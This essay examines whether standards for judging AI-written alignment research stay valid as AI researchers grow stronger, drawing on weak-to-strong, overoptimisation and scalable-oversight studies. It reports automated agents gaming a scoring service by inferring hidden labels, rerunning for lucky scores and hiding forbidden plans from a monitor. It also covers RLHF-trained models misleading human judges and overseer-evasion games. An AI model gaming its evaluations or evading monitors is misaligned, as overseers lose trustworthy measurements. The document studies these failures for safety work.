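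This version of the result applies to predicting numbers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification. Charikar and colleagues also allow the truth to lie slightly outside the region, which adds an error term. In their experiments, the student's gain closely matched the misfit.

It is hard to know whether the truth is in or near the region. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which a laboratory would see the same teacher labels, the same student and the same misfit of 1. Training on the labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one world and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. In both, the student can't represent part of the truth, and it discards the information about that part in the teacher's labels. That information is right in one world and wrong in the other, and the laboratory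 couldn't tell which world it is in from any amount of unlabelled data.

So disagreement with a weak reviewer isn't enough to show that a new AI researcher has improved. It might be correcting the reviewer, or it might have lost something the reviewer knew. However, Li and Cai find that a laboratory may not need many correct labels to tell which. In their theory, the number depends on how much the existing information leaves unresolved, not on the size of the student's internal representation. They caution that ordinary fine-tuning of a neural network doesn't satisfy their assumption of linearity.

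### A better researcher doesn't make the old standard valid

Even if a laboratory knew that a student had beaten its teacher, it would still need to find out whether the teacher can judge the student's work. We can see this by returning to the supervisor with 70 percent accuracy and the student with 85 percent. Suppose the task has two possible answers, and the supervisor now reviews 100 of the student's answers, accepting those it agrees with. The result depends on how many of the student's 15 mistakes the supervisor would also make:

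| Student's mistakes that the supervisor shares | Miss rate | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 5 of 15 | 33% | 29% | 8% |
| 12 of 15 | 80% | 21% | 15% |
| 15 of 15 | 100% | 18% | 18% |

The PGR is 75 percent in every row, so the laboratory can't work out the miss rate from it. If the supervisor and student made mistakes independently, they would share four or five of the student's 15, and the supervisor's review would help. But the student learned from this supervisor and probably picked up some of its mistakes. If they share 12, the supervisor accepts 80 percent of the student's wrong answers and 79 percent of its right ones, so its approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right. In that case, when the two disagree, the supervisor is wrong 18 times out of 21.

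When a student copies fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, its answers can improve while the supervisor catches a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. In the row with 12 shared mistakes, the student has copied 40 percent of the supervisor's 30 mistakes. A stronger student might copy only six of them and make just one mistake of its own. It would be right 93 percent of the time, but the supervisor would miss six of the student's seven mistakes, or 86 percent.

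Measuring PGR also requires correct labels, both to train the weak supervisor and the ceiling model and to score all three models. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. They acknowledge that nobody will have such labels for superhuman work that people can't evaluate. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the same problem and used PGR as their score, so they too relied on tasks with known answers.

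A laboratory could replace the old reviewer with the student. Burns and colleagues hoped that their approach might eventually produce superhuman reward models and safety classifiers, which could then help align superhuman models. But the student would be a new standard, and the laboratory would have to measure its miss rate too.

A side experiment in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests a way to combine weak and correct labels. A simple classifier, trained on correct labels to read answers from a model's internal activations, was right 72 percent of the time on the original model and 78 percent on a model first trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. So training on weak labels can make a model's knowledge easier to read, even when the model's answers still reflect the supervisor's mistakes. Someone must still supply correct labels for the classifier.

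### From easy problems to hard ones

A laboratory could avoid flawed verdicts by training only on problems easy enough for people to judge reliably, and hope that the ability carries over to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* using MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems at five levels of difficulty. They trained one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to grade them, using solutions and grades for levels 1 to 3 only. For each harder problem, the first model wrote many solutions, and the researchers chose the answer by a vote weighted by the evaluator's grades.

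The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was greater on harder problems. With a weighted vote over 1,024 solutions per problem, the larger of two models reached 52.5 percent on a test covering all five levels. With a simple vote over 256 solutions, the same model reached at most 46 percent after training on easy problems, though the comparison is imperfect because the number of solutions differed. An evaluator with 7 billion parameters could also improve the answers of a model with 34 billion, so a weaker evaluator was of some use to a stronger model.

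Sun and colleagues had partly similar results in programming. They trained an evaluator on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs. For the larger model, this raised the share of interview-level problems solved completely from 6 percent with a single answer to 10.7 percent. On competition problems, the hardest level, the share rose from 1 to 3 percent for the larger model and from 0 to 3 percent for the smaller one, but there were only 100 problems, so these gains are just two or three more solutions.

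These results are good evidence that the ability to grade can carry over to somewhat harder problems. They don't give a miss rate, because Sun and colleagues mainly measured how much the evaluator improved the final answers. Picking the best of several solutions is easier than deciding whether a solution is right. An evaluator might grade every hard solution highly and the correct ones slightly higher. It would choose well between solutions, but a laboratory that kept its old pass mark would accept nearly all of them.

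*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) tested whether the ability to solve problems carries over from easy problems to hard ones. Models trained on easy data improved on hard questions by 70 to 100 percent as much as models trained on hard data. That percentage may fall when the gap in difficulty gets large enough. The experimenters needed correct answers to score the models, so they couldn't test unsolved scientific questions, and they couldn't rule out that the models had memorised some answers.

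Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, were less optimistic. They used the results of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, and split each dataset into ten groups from easiest to hardest. Then they trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. It helped less on more distant groups, where models sometimes did worse than they had without the training.

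The training method may explain part of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate example answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning-type problems and found that training on easier problems improved results on harder ones with every method except plain imitation. A form of reinforcement learning did best, though accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex.

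### Whether anyone can validate a stand-in task

In these experiments, researchers could check the hard answers afterwards. In alignment research they often won't be able to, which is the main objection to relying on this kind of transfer there. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of developers who want an AI to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. People can't reliably grade such designs, so the developers train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can score those predictions. Both tasks seem to require understanding what drives a model's behaviour, so skill at one might carry over to the other.

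But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may only get good at predicting their results. And to find out whether its skill has carried over, the developers would have to grade the experiments it designs, which they couldn't do in the first place.

Bowkis and colleagues are also sceptical that training on a growing number of checkable tasks will solve this. AI systems have become good at some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but people judge writing reliably and can provide good training data for it. That success is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will do well on tasks where people's judgment is systematically wrong.

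Carlsmith proposed a way around the problem a year earlier. Suppose people can evaluate answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2, which is evidence of how well an AI trained on easier problems would do on level 3. With many such experiments, researchers could develop a science of how AI behaviour generalizes and use it to predict results they can't check, as long as the AI isn't scheming.

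Bowkis and colleagues cite his essay and agree that a detailed enough understanding of generalization would remove the need to grade the hard task. Their other solution is to grade it better, using scalable oversight methods, which have an uneven record so far. The remaining dispute is over how much we can infer about the step to level 3 from a successful step from level 1 to level 2.

What happens at one step tells us a lot about the next if the two steps are alike, but the evidence so far gives reasons to doubt that they are. Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks and less of it on chess, so the trend on one task could have misled someone about the other. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty had little or no relation to how difficult tasks are for language models, so steps that look even to people may be very uneven for an AI.

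The step may also involve a different kind of task. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that applying a procedure to a problem presented in a new form is harder for models than applying it to a more complex problem in the same form. Moving from predicting test results to designing experiments looks more like a change of form than an increase in complexity, and it is arguably a much bigger change than those in the paper.

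Researchers could still build trust in a science of generalization by testing its predictions. They could predict an AI's error rate on a set of hard tasks before looking at the correct answers, then repeat this for different kinds of tasks and gaps in difficulty. If the predictions kept coming true across these changes, relying on them where nobody can check would be more reasonable. In 2023, Burns and colleagues listed both estimating such errors without labels and extrapolating them to much larger models as open problems. But researchers can only test predictions on tasks that someone can grade, so applying them to tasks that nobody can grade would always be an extrapolation.

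## When the work is optimised to pass the standard

A flawed paper can get past reviewers by accident or because the process that produced it favours whatever passes. An AI researcher can make many attempts and submit the one with the best score, or its developers can train it on reviewers' verdicts until reviewers approve more of its work. In both cases, the standard's error rates were measured on work that nobody had optimised to pass it, so they can stop applying even if the standard and the researcher's ability stay the same.

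### The best of many noisy scores

Most scores contain random error, because a benchmark has a limited number of questions and training the same model twice gives slightly different results. If a researcher tries ten equally good methods and reports the best score, that score will on average exceed the method's true quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error (a measure of its typical size). With 100 methods, the excess is about 2.5 standard deviations. These figures assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

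The same thing happens with a pass mark. Suppose a worthless method has a 2 percent chance of passing by luck. A researcher who tries ten such methods has an 18 percent chance that at least one passes, and one who tries 100 has an 87 percent chance. A laboratory that measured the 2 percent on researchers who tried once would greatly underestimate how often a researcher who tries 100 times can report a worthless method that passed. AI researchers are more likely to make many attempts because each one takes them little time and effort.

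Usually the attempts aren't equally good, so part of the winner's lead is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how large that part is when both quality and error follow bell curves:

real share of the lead = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

In an invented example, the quality of a researcher's methods has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the error in measuring it has a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score in 100 attempts will then beat the average by about 12.5 points, with 8 coming from quality and 4.5 from luck. For a more consistent researcher whose quality has a standard deviation of only 1 point, the highest score will beat the average by about 7.9 points, with 7.1 coming from luck. So the winning score can become less informative as a researcher gets more consistent,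 even when its average work is better.

In this simple case, picking the highest score is still sensible. The winner's score overstates its quality, but on average the winner is at least as good as the others, and scoring it again on fresh data would give an unbiased estimate.

### Training against an imperfect grader

Systematic errors cause more trouble. If a grader mistakes length for quality, the highest-scoring attempts will tend to be long, and making more attempts won't average that out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

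Gao and colleagues measured the effect using reward models as graders. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they optimised a language model's answers against a small grader and checked them with the large one. To optimise the answers, they either generated many and picked the highest-scoring one, or used reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write answers that the small grader scores highly.

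With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the small grader's score kept climbing. When they picked the best of many answers, the gain in true quality followed this formula:

gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and a and b are constants that depend on the grader. True quality therefore peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, and at twice that distance the answers are no better than before optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

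Larger graders, and graders trained on more judgements, withstood more optimisation. The size of the model that wrote the answers made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its true quality peaked at almost the same distance. The gap between the small grader's score and the true score was also nearly the same for both models.

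This is one of the few direct tests of whether a fixed standard breaks down sooner for a stronger author, and in this case it didn't. But Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of author model in any detail. They also note that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately, and that their formulas may fail for models that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same general pattern in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate grader. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for true quality. Correcting for the length of answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. If larger models exploit less obvious features,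 their faults may be harder for a reviewer to spot, though the experiment didn't test that.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula for how the achievable quality depends on the number of human judgements used to train the grader. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments where a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the judgements and the graders had 0.6 to 4 billion. A laboratory might use a formula like this to decide how hard it can safely optimise against a standard.

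However, these experiments treat a model's verdicts as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's judgements can also differ from what they really want, for instance when an answer only appears to be what they asked for. That kind of error matters most for research review, but these experiments can't measure it because their judge is right by definition.

### People judging work trained on approval

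Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training chatbots on approval, to train two models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, the reading test in the debate experiments, and the other wrote programs. People judged output from before and after training without knowing which version had produced it, and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

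Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output, counting only items that both versions got wrong:

| Training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a grader built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general grader of chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
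| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The miss rate rose by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6. All else being equal, the odds that accepted output is wrong rise by the same factor. A lab that saw only the approval figures would conclude that the model had improved.

Judges spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. The mistakes had changed. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterwards, some passed every test the judges wrote but were still wrong. These programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on those tests. In the reading task, wrong answers had often contradicted themselves. After training, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing.

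It is doubtful how far these results apply to ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the original code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. Chandna and colleagues corrected the problems in one of the three settings and found no evidence for the original claims there. They don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

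The reward in the programming experiment was designed to be easy to exploit. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The reward tracked human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts tracked another's, but a program could earn it and still fail harder tests. The human judgements may still show what can happen when developers optimise work against a weak standard, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in normal training. The miss rates in the table shouldn't be used as estimates outside the experiments that produced them.

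In the original study, when Wen and colleagues trained models on whether the output was correct, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. So optimisation isn't harmful in itself, but it becomes harmful when what people reward can differ from what they want.

### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which automated researchers worked to raise a score. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a strong model using only a weak model's labels, and were scored on the performance gap recovered (PGR).

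Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chatbot preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents worked for another five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents never saw the correct labels. They sent predictions to a scoring service, which returned a PGR, and they could do so as often as they liked. As the researchers point out, this largely turned their test into something the agents could tune against. The agents took several kinds of shortcut across the project's three tasks:

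- They exploited patterns in the data that happened to go along with correct labels but had nothing to do with learning from a weak supervisor.
- They repeated training from different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- They used the feedback from the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels.
- On a coding task, they found the right answers by a route that needed neither the weak model nor the strong one.

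None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With more practical limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still took the same shortcuts.

The researchers had already tried to make the tasks hard to exploit. They had removed known patterns from the data, for example by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. This matters for calibration because they had fixed the weaknesses they could think of, and the agents still found others.

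Test data from a different source didn't always expose the shortcuts either. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the new data, presumably because it contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore kept both tasks out of the main competition and used them only to see whether ideas from the chatbot task carried over.

The 0.97 isn't just the product of shortcuts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the researchers detected the gamed entries and disqualified them. They then tried the two best ideas on the other tasks, adjusting only the settings:

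| PGR | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best idea | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best idea | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best idea clearly worked beyond the data the agents had used to find it. It may have scored lower on coding partly because it was selected on the original task, or because the method suits coding less well. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The second idea failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

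Wen, Qiu and colleagues also used one of the agents' ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4 at production scale on judgements of helpfulness. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the method described in the technical report had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, well below the 0.97. The researchers suspect they drew out the large model's knowledge poorly, and they tried only this one idea. But they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data at hand.

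So a high score was good evidence that an idea worked on similar problems, but weak evidence that it would help a much larger model. Helping the larger model is what matters for alignment, and nobody had calibrated the score to predict that.

### Stricter rules

Four months later, Anthropic published a second study with a more demanding standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of sticking to the truth) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

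Each training method had to raise the scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The agents didn't see the benchmark questions. They knew there was another benchmark, but not which one.

Before training a model, an agent wrote a short paper describing the method. The system froze the paper so that the agent couldn't rewrite the reasoning to suit the result. One AI monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model. A second monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. A separate program then scored the trained model and disqualified it if its general ability had fallen significantly.

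The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy and the highest was for reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for the real goal. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model converses with another to provoke bad behaviour. They had used the hidden benchmark to choose between the leading methods, but they made no choices based on Petri's results, so those results were not biased by selection. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every kind of failure.

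They also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods. For each of the seven failures these researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. But the safety researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that taking the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

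The audit results contain a hint of the same problem. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on a ten-point scale where lower is safer, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, a method from the middle scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The winners therefore did little or no better in the audit than methods from the middle of the ranking. This is what we would expect if the top methods led because of luck or quirks of the benchmarks. But the test covered four methods for each of two failures, and the researchers say it can't rule out slow real improvement.

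The clearest evidence for any single rule comes from an experiment that removed the requirement to improve several benchmarks. One team of agents had to improve only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9 percent). Three more teams each worked on one benchmark for harmful requests. Each team improved its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. A laboratory that judged each method only by the benchmark its team had worked on would have been wrong to accept all four.

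### Work at the edge of what the rules allow

Some of the August checks had a tolerance. For example, a method failed the ability check only if the trained model was worse by more than chance could explain. With 200 test questions on following instructions, the check detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

All ten winning methods lowered this score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could have been chance, so each method passed. But a drop in all ten looks more like a real decline that the check was too coarse to detect. Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't certify that ability is unchanged.

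Two larger runs show the same thing more clearly. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The easiest way to make a model look safer is to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones, so a method failed if it made the model refuse significantly more harmless requests.

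For the smaller model, the best method that passed scored 21.6. Every method that scored higher failed the refusal check, including the top one at 48.0. The accepted method rated 1.047 for needless refusals on a scale from 1 to 10. This was over the limit of 1.024, but the method passed because the limit was just within the margin of error. The accepted method for the 72-billion-parameter model was also slightly over its limit and passed for the same reason.

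The excess was tiny in both cases, and the refusal check stopped much worse methods, so the standard mostly worked. The pattern still matters for calibration, because optimisation pushes work towards the limit, where a noisy check makes most of its mistakes. Without optimisation, only some of the work falls close to the limit, and a generous tolerance does little harm. A miss rate measured on ordinary submissions will therefore underestimate the rate for submissions selected by a long search.

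### Matching the rules to the earlier faults

Some of the August rules follow advice in the April report, which recommended using several datasets during the search and testing the resulting ideas on entirely new ones. The other matches in this table are an inference from comparing the two studies, and the researchers don't make them:

| Fault in April | Rule in August | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
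| Agents exploited patterns in one set of data | Methods had to improve several benchmarks at once | Advice in the April report |
| Ideas worked less well elsewhere | A hidden benchmark, audits and larger models tested the winners | Partly advice in the April report |
| Agents learned hidden labels from the scoring service | Agents submitted trained models instead of predictions | Inference |
| Agents found answers without the weak supervisor | A monitor reviewed the code before training | Inference |
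| Agents kept the luckiest run | A monitor looked for repeated runs afterwards | Inference |

The frozen descriptions don't address any of the faults in the April report. They would help more with the undisclosed dataset changes that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah found in earlier systems, because a reviewer could compare the description with what the agent did.

After the main runs, another AI check searched the record of each of the 1,601 attempted methods, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky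 re-run of a method that was already good. None became a reported result.

The most common form of cheating was thus a deliberate version of picking the best noisy score. The rules forbid an agent from running one method 20 times and reporting the best result, but they allow it to try 20 slightly different methods. If those methods are about equally good, the winning score is inflated just as much. Catching every cheat would therefore not stop selection from inflating scores, so the hidden benchmark and the audits matter even when researchers are honest.

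The two studies can't show whether the stricter rules made the agents cheat less. The April report doesn't include the number of attempts that involved shortcuts, so there is no earlier rate to compare with 2.4 percent. The agents in the later study also ran on a newer model and worked on a different problem. They had to submit a trained model that behaved better, which may offer fewer shortcuts than predicting hidden labels.

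The number of cheats that nobody caught is also unknown. If the check found half of all cheats, the true total would be 78, and if it found a tenth, the total would be 390, almost a quarter of all methods. Claude Sonnet 5 did the first scan, but Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, reviewed the code beforehand and confirmed the suspected cases. Opus 4.8 may accept tricks as a reviewer that it would use as a researcher.

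The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that, under the August rules, known shortcuts did not produce the reported results, and the reported methods passed tests that the agents hadn't optimised against. This is much better evidence than a high score on one task.

It may not hold for a more determined researcher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and warn that a researcher more intent on reward could manipulate evaluations, overfit the hidden data or tamper with the scoring.

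### A weaker model improves a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong agent trained a much weaker model. The plan for each generation of models to help align the next requires a weaker agent to train a stronger model. The August study includes an early trial of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of it. The two were close in ability, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the Opus version 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

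Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. Over about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 datasets, aiming to reduce all ten failures at once. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the evidence is weaker than in the main runs. Petri was an independent test in those runs, whereas here it supplied the score that Sonnet 5 was trying to raise, and 65 percent is the best of more than 50 attempts. The researchers also rejected data that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested, which rules out two obvious ways of looking safer. A new audit not used during the search would show how much of the 65 percent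 is real.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that the trial measures only the ten failures and provides little evidence about overall alignment. They also expect benchmarks to need adjusting for each model as the tasks become too easy. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, but they could become dangerous in a stronger successor. Without a benchmark, agents have no score to improve, and a model could meet every requirement in the August study while having such a failure.

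## Using stronger AI reviewers as the researchers get stronger

Most of the problems described so far arise when the standard stays the same while the researcher improves. The strongest counterargument is that the standard can improve too. In the sandwiching experiments, a person judged the work with help from an AI. A laboratory could instead have each generation of AI review the next generation's work, so that no reviewer has to judge a researcher far more capable than itself.

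In a simple setting, updating a standard does fix it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested fixed standards on weaker and stronger models. With a fixed set of programming tests, the share of wrong answers accepted ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. At first, with a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models also accepted wrong mathematics answers more often from the stronger of two Llama models.

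Iyengar then gave each Llama model its own pass mark, set so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed. Only nine of the 19 reward models then accepted the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's, which is about what chance would produce. The problem was therefore an outdated pass mark. But to set the new one, Iyengar had to know which of the stronger model's answers were correct.

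### One step of the chain

Suppose Agent N has passed its safety assessment, and people have measured how well it reviews current research. Agent N+1, which is slightly stronger, submits a paper, and Agent N reviews it. For acceptance to mean what it used to, several things must be true:

- Agent N reports the flaws it finds. A scheming reviewer could let them through on purpose.
- Agent N can still recognise flaws in work slightly better than the work people tested it on.
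- Agent N+1's mistakes are mostly not ones that Agent N would make too.
- Agent N+1 is a good reviewer as well as a good researcher, because it will have to judge Agent N+2.

Agent N+1's accepted papers show that it can do research, but not how many flaws it misses in other agents' work. *Pramana* (2026) describes a regress in which people need either ground truth or a stronger judge to measure an AI judge's accuracy, and then have to check the stronger judge. A chain of reviewers therefore still needs some work with known verdicts at each step, though it might need less if error rates change slowly from one generation to the next.

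A reviewer weaker than the author can also be too harsh. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. These judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as a mistake. In a chain, the author is usually stronger than the reviewer, so this kind of reviewer would reject a lot of sound work. Like the weak supervisor reviewing its own student, it would also accept every mistake it shares with the author.

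### Games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight depends on the gap in ability. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the probability of winning:

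probability that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

If the ratings are equal, each side wins half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. They compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. General ability may help one side of a game more than the other, so an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's doesn't necessarily have a 9 percent chance of winning.

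| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is arguing for the right answer | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Both sides improve, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the opponent has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, the opponent more | 10.0% |
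| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseers improve, the escaping AI hardly does | 9.4% |

The percentages are for a chain in which each overseen model becomes the next overseer, with the number of steps chosen to give the best result. Engels and colleagues calculated them from lines fitted to games that each tested only a single step. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the games could not test even one gap of 400 points. The result for Debate also looks better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

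These games are very different from research review. The opponents were instructed to deceive, whereas an honest researcher isn't trying to get its mistakes past anyone, although training it on approval can have a similar effect. Each game also has a winner, with no equivalent of a paper that is partly right.

How often an overseer loses a game also differs from how often it misses a flaw. In Backdoor Code, the opponent loses if it can't write a working backdoor or if the overseer catches the one it writes. Stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but each was no more likely to get past the overseer. A roughly steady miss rate would support keeping an old standard, but these backdoors were simple and often obvious to a person.

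### Whether smaller steps help

The formula for a chain is more useful for understanding research review than the percentages are. A chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' probabilities of success. Each step is easier when the steps are smaller, but the chain then needs more of them.

Which effect is larger depends on whether the overseer has the easier job. The table applies their formula to an invented case in which the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. The overseer's advantage is a model's rating as overseer minus its rating as opponent.

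| Overseer's advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% | 87% |

Dividing the gap into small steps between generations helps only if catching a flaw is a good deal easier than getting one past the reviewer. Otherwise it makes things worse, because even an overseer as able as its opponent wins only half the time. When the reviewer has this advantage, a few steps help a lot, but too many start to do harm.

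It seems plausible that stronger AI reviewers can keep up with stronger AI researchers when they can rerun the code or look up a reference. This is less clear when they have to judge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one, since the reviewer then has to do much the same reasoning as the author.

### Ten small risks

A small risk at each step becomes a large one over many steps. If each step has a 95 percent chance of keeping the standard valid, and the steps are independent, the chance that it is still valid after ten steps is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. To have a 90 percent chance after ten steps, a laboratory would need about a 99 percent chance at each step.

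The 95 percent is only an illustration, and the steps may not be independent. If one weakness affects all of them, they will tend to succeed or fail together. The chance that all ten succeed is then higher than 60 percent, but a failure at one step is also more likely to continue through later steps.

The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs a lapsed standard, but later reviewers will be better and might find mistakes that earlier ones missed. If each new generation has a 20 percent chance of noticing and repairing a lapsed standard, the chance that the standard is valid after ten steps rises from 60 to 81 percent. With a 50 percent chance of repair, it rises to 91 percent.

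Such repairs do happen. In 2024, three engineers checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified and missed the faults that OpenAI found two years later. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that such repair works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence, and that a whole field's credibility can fall as well as rise.

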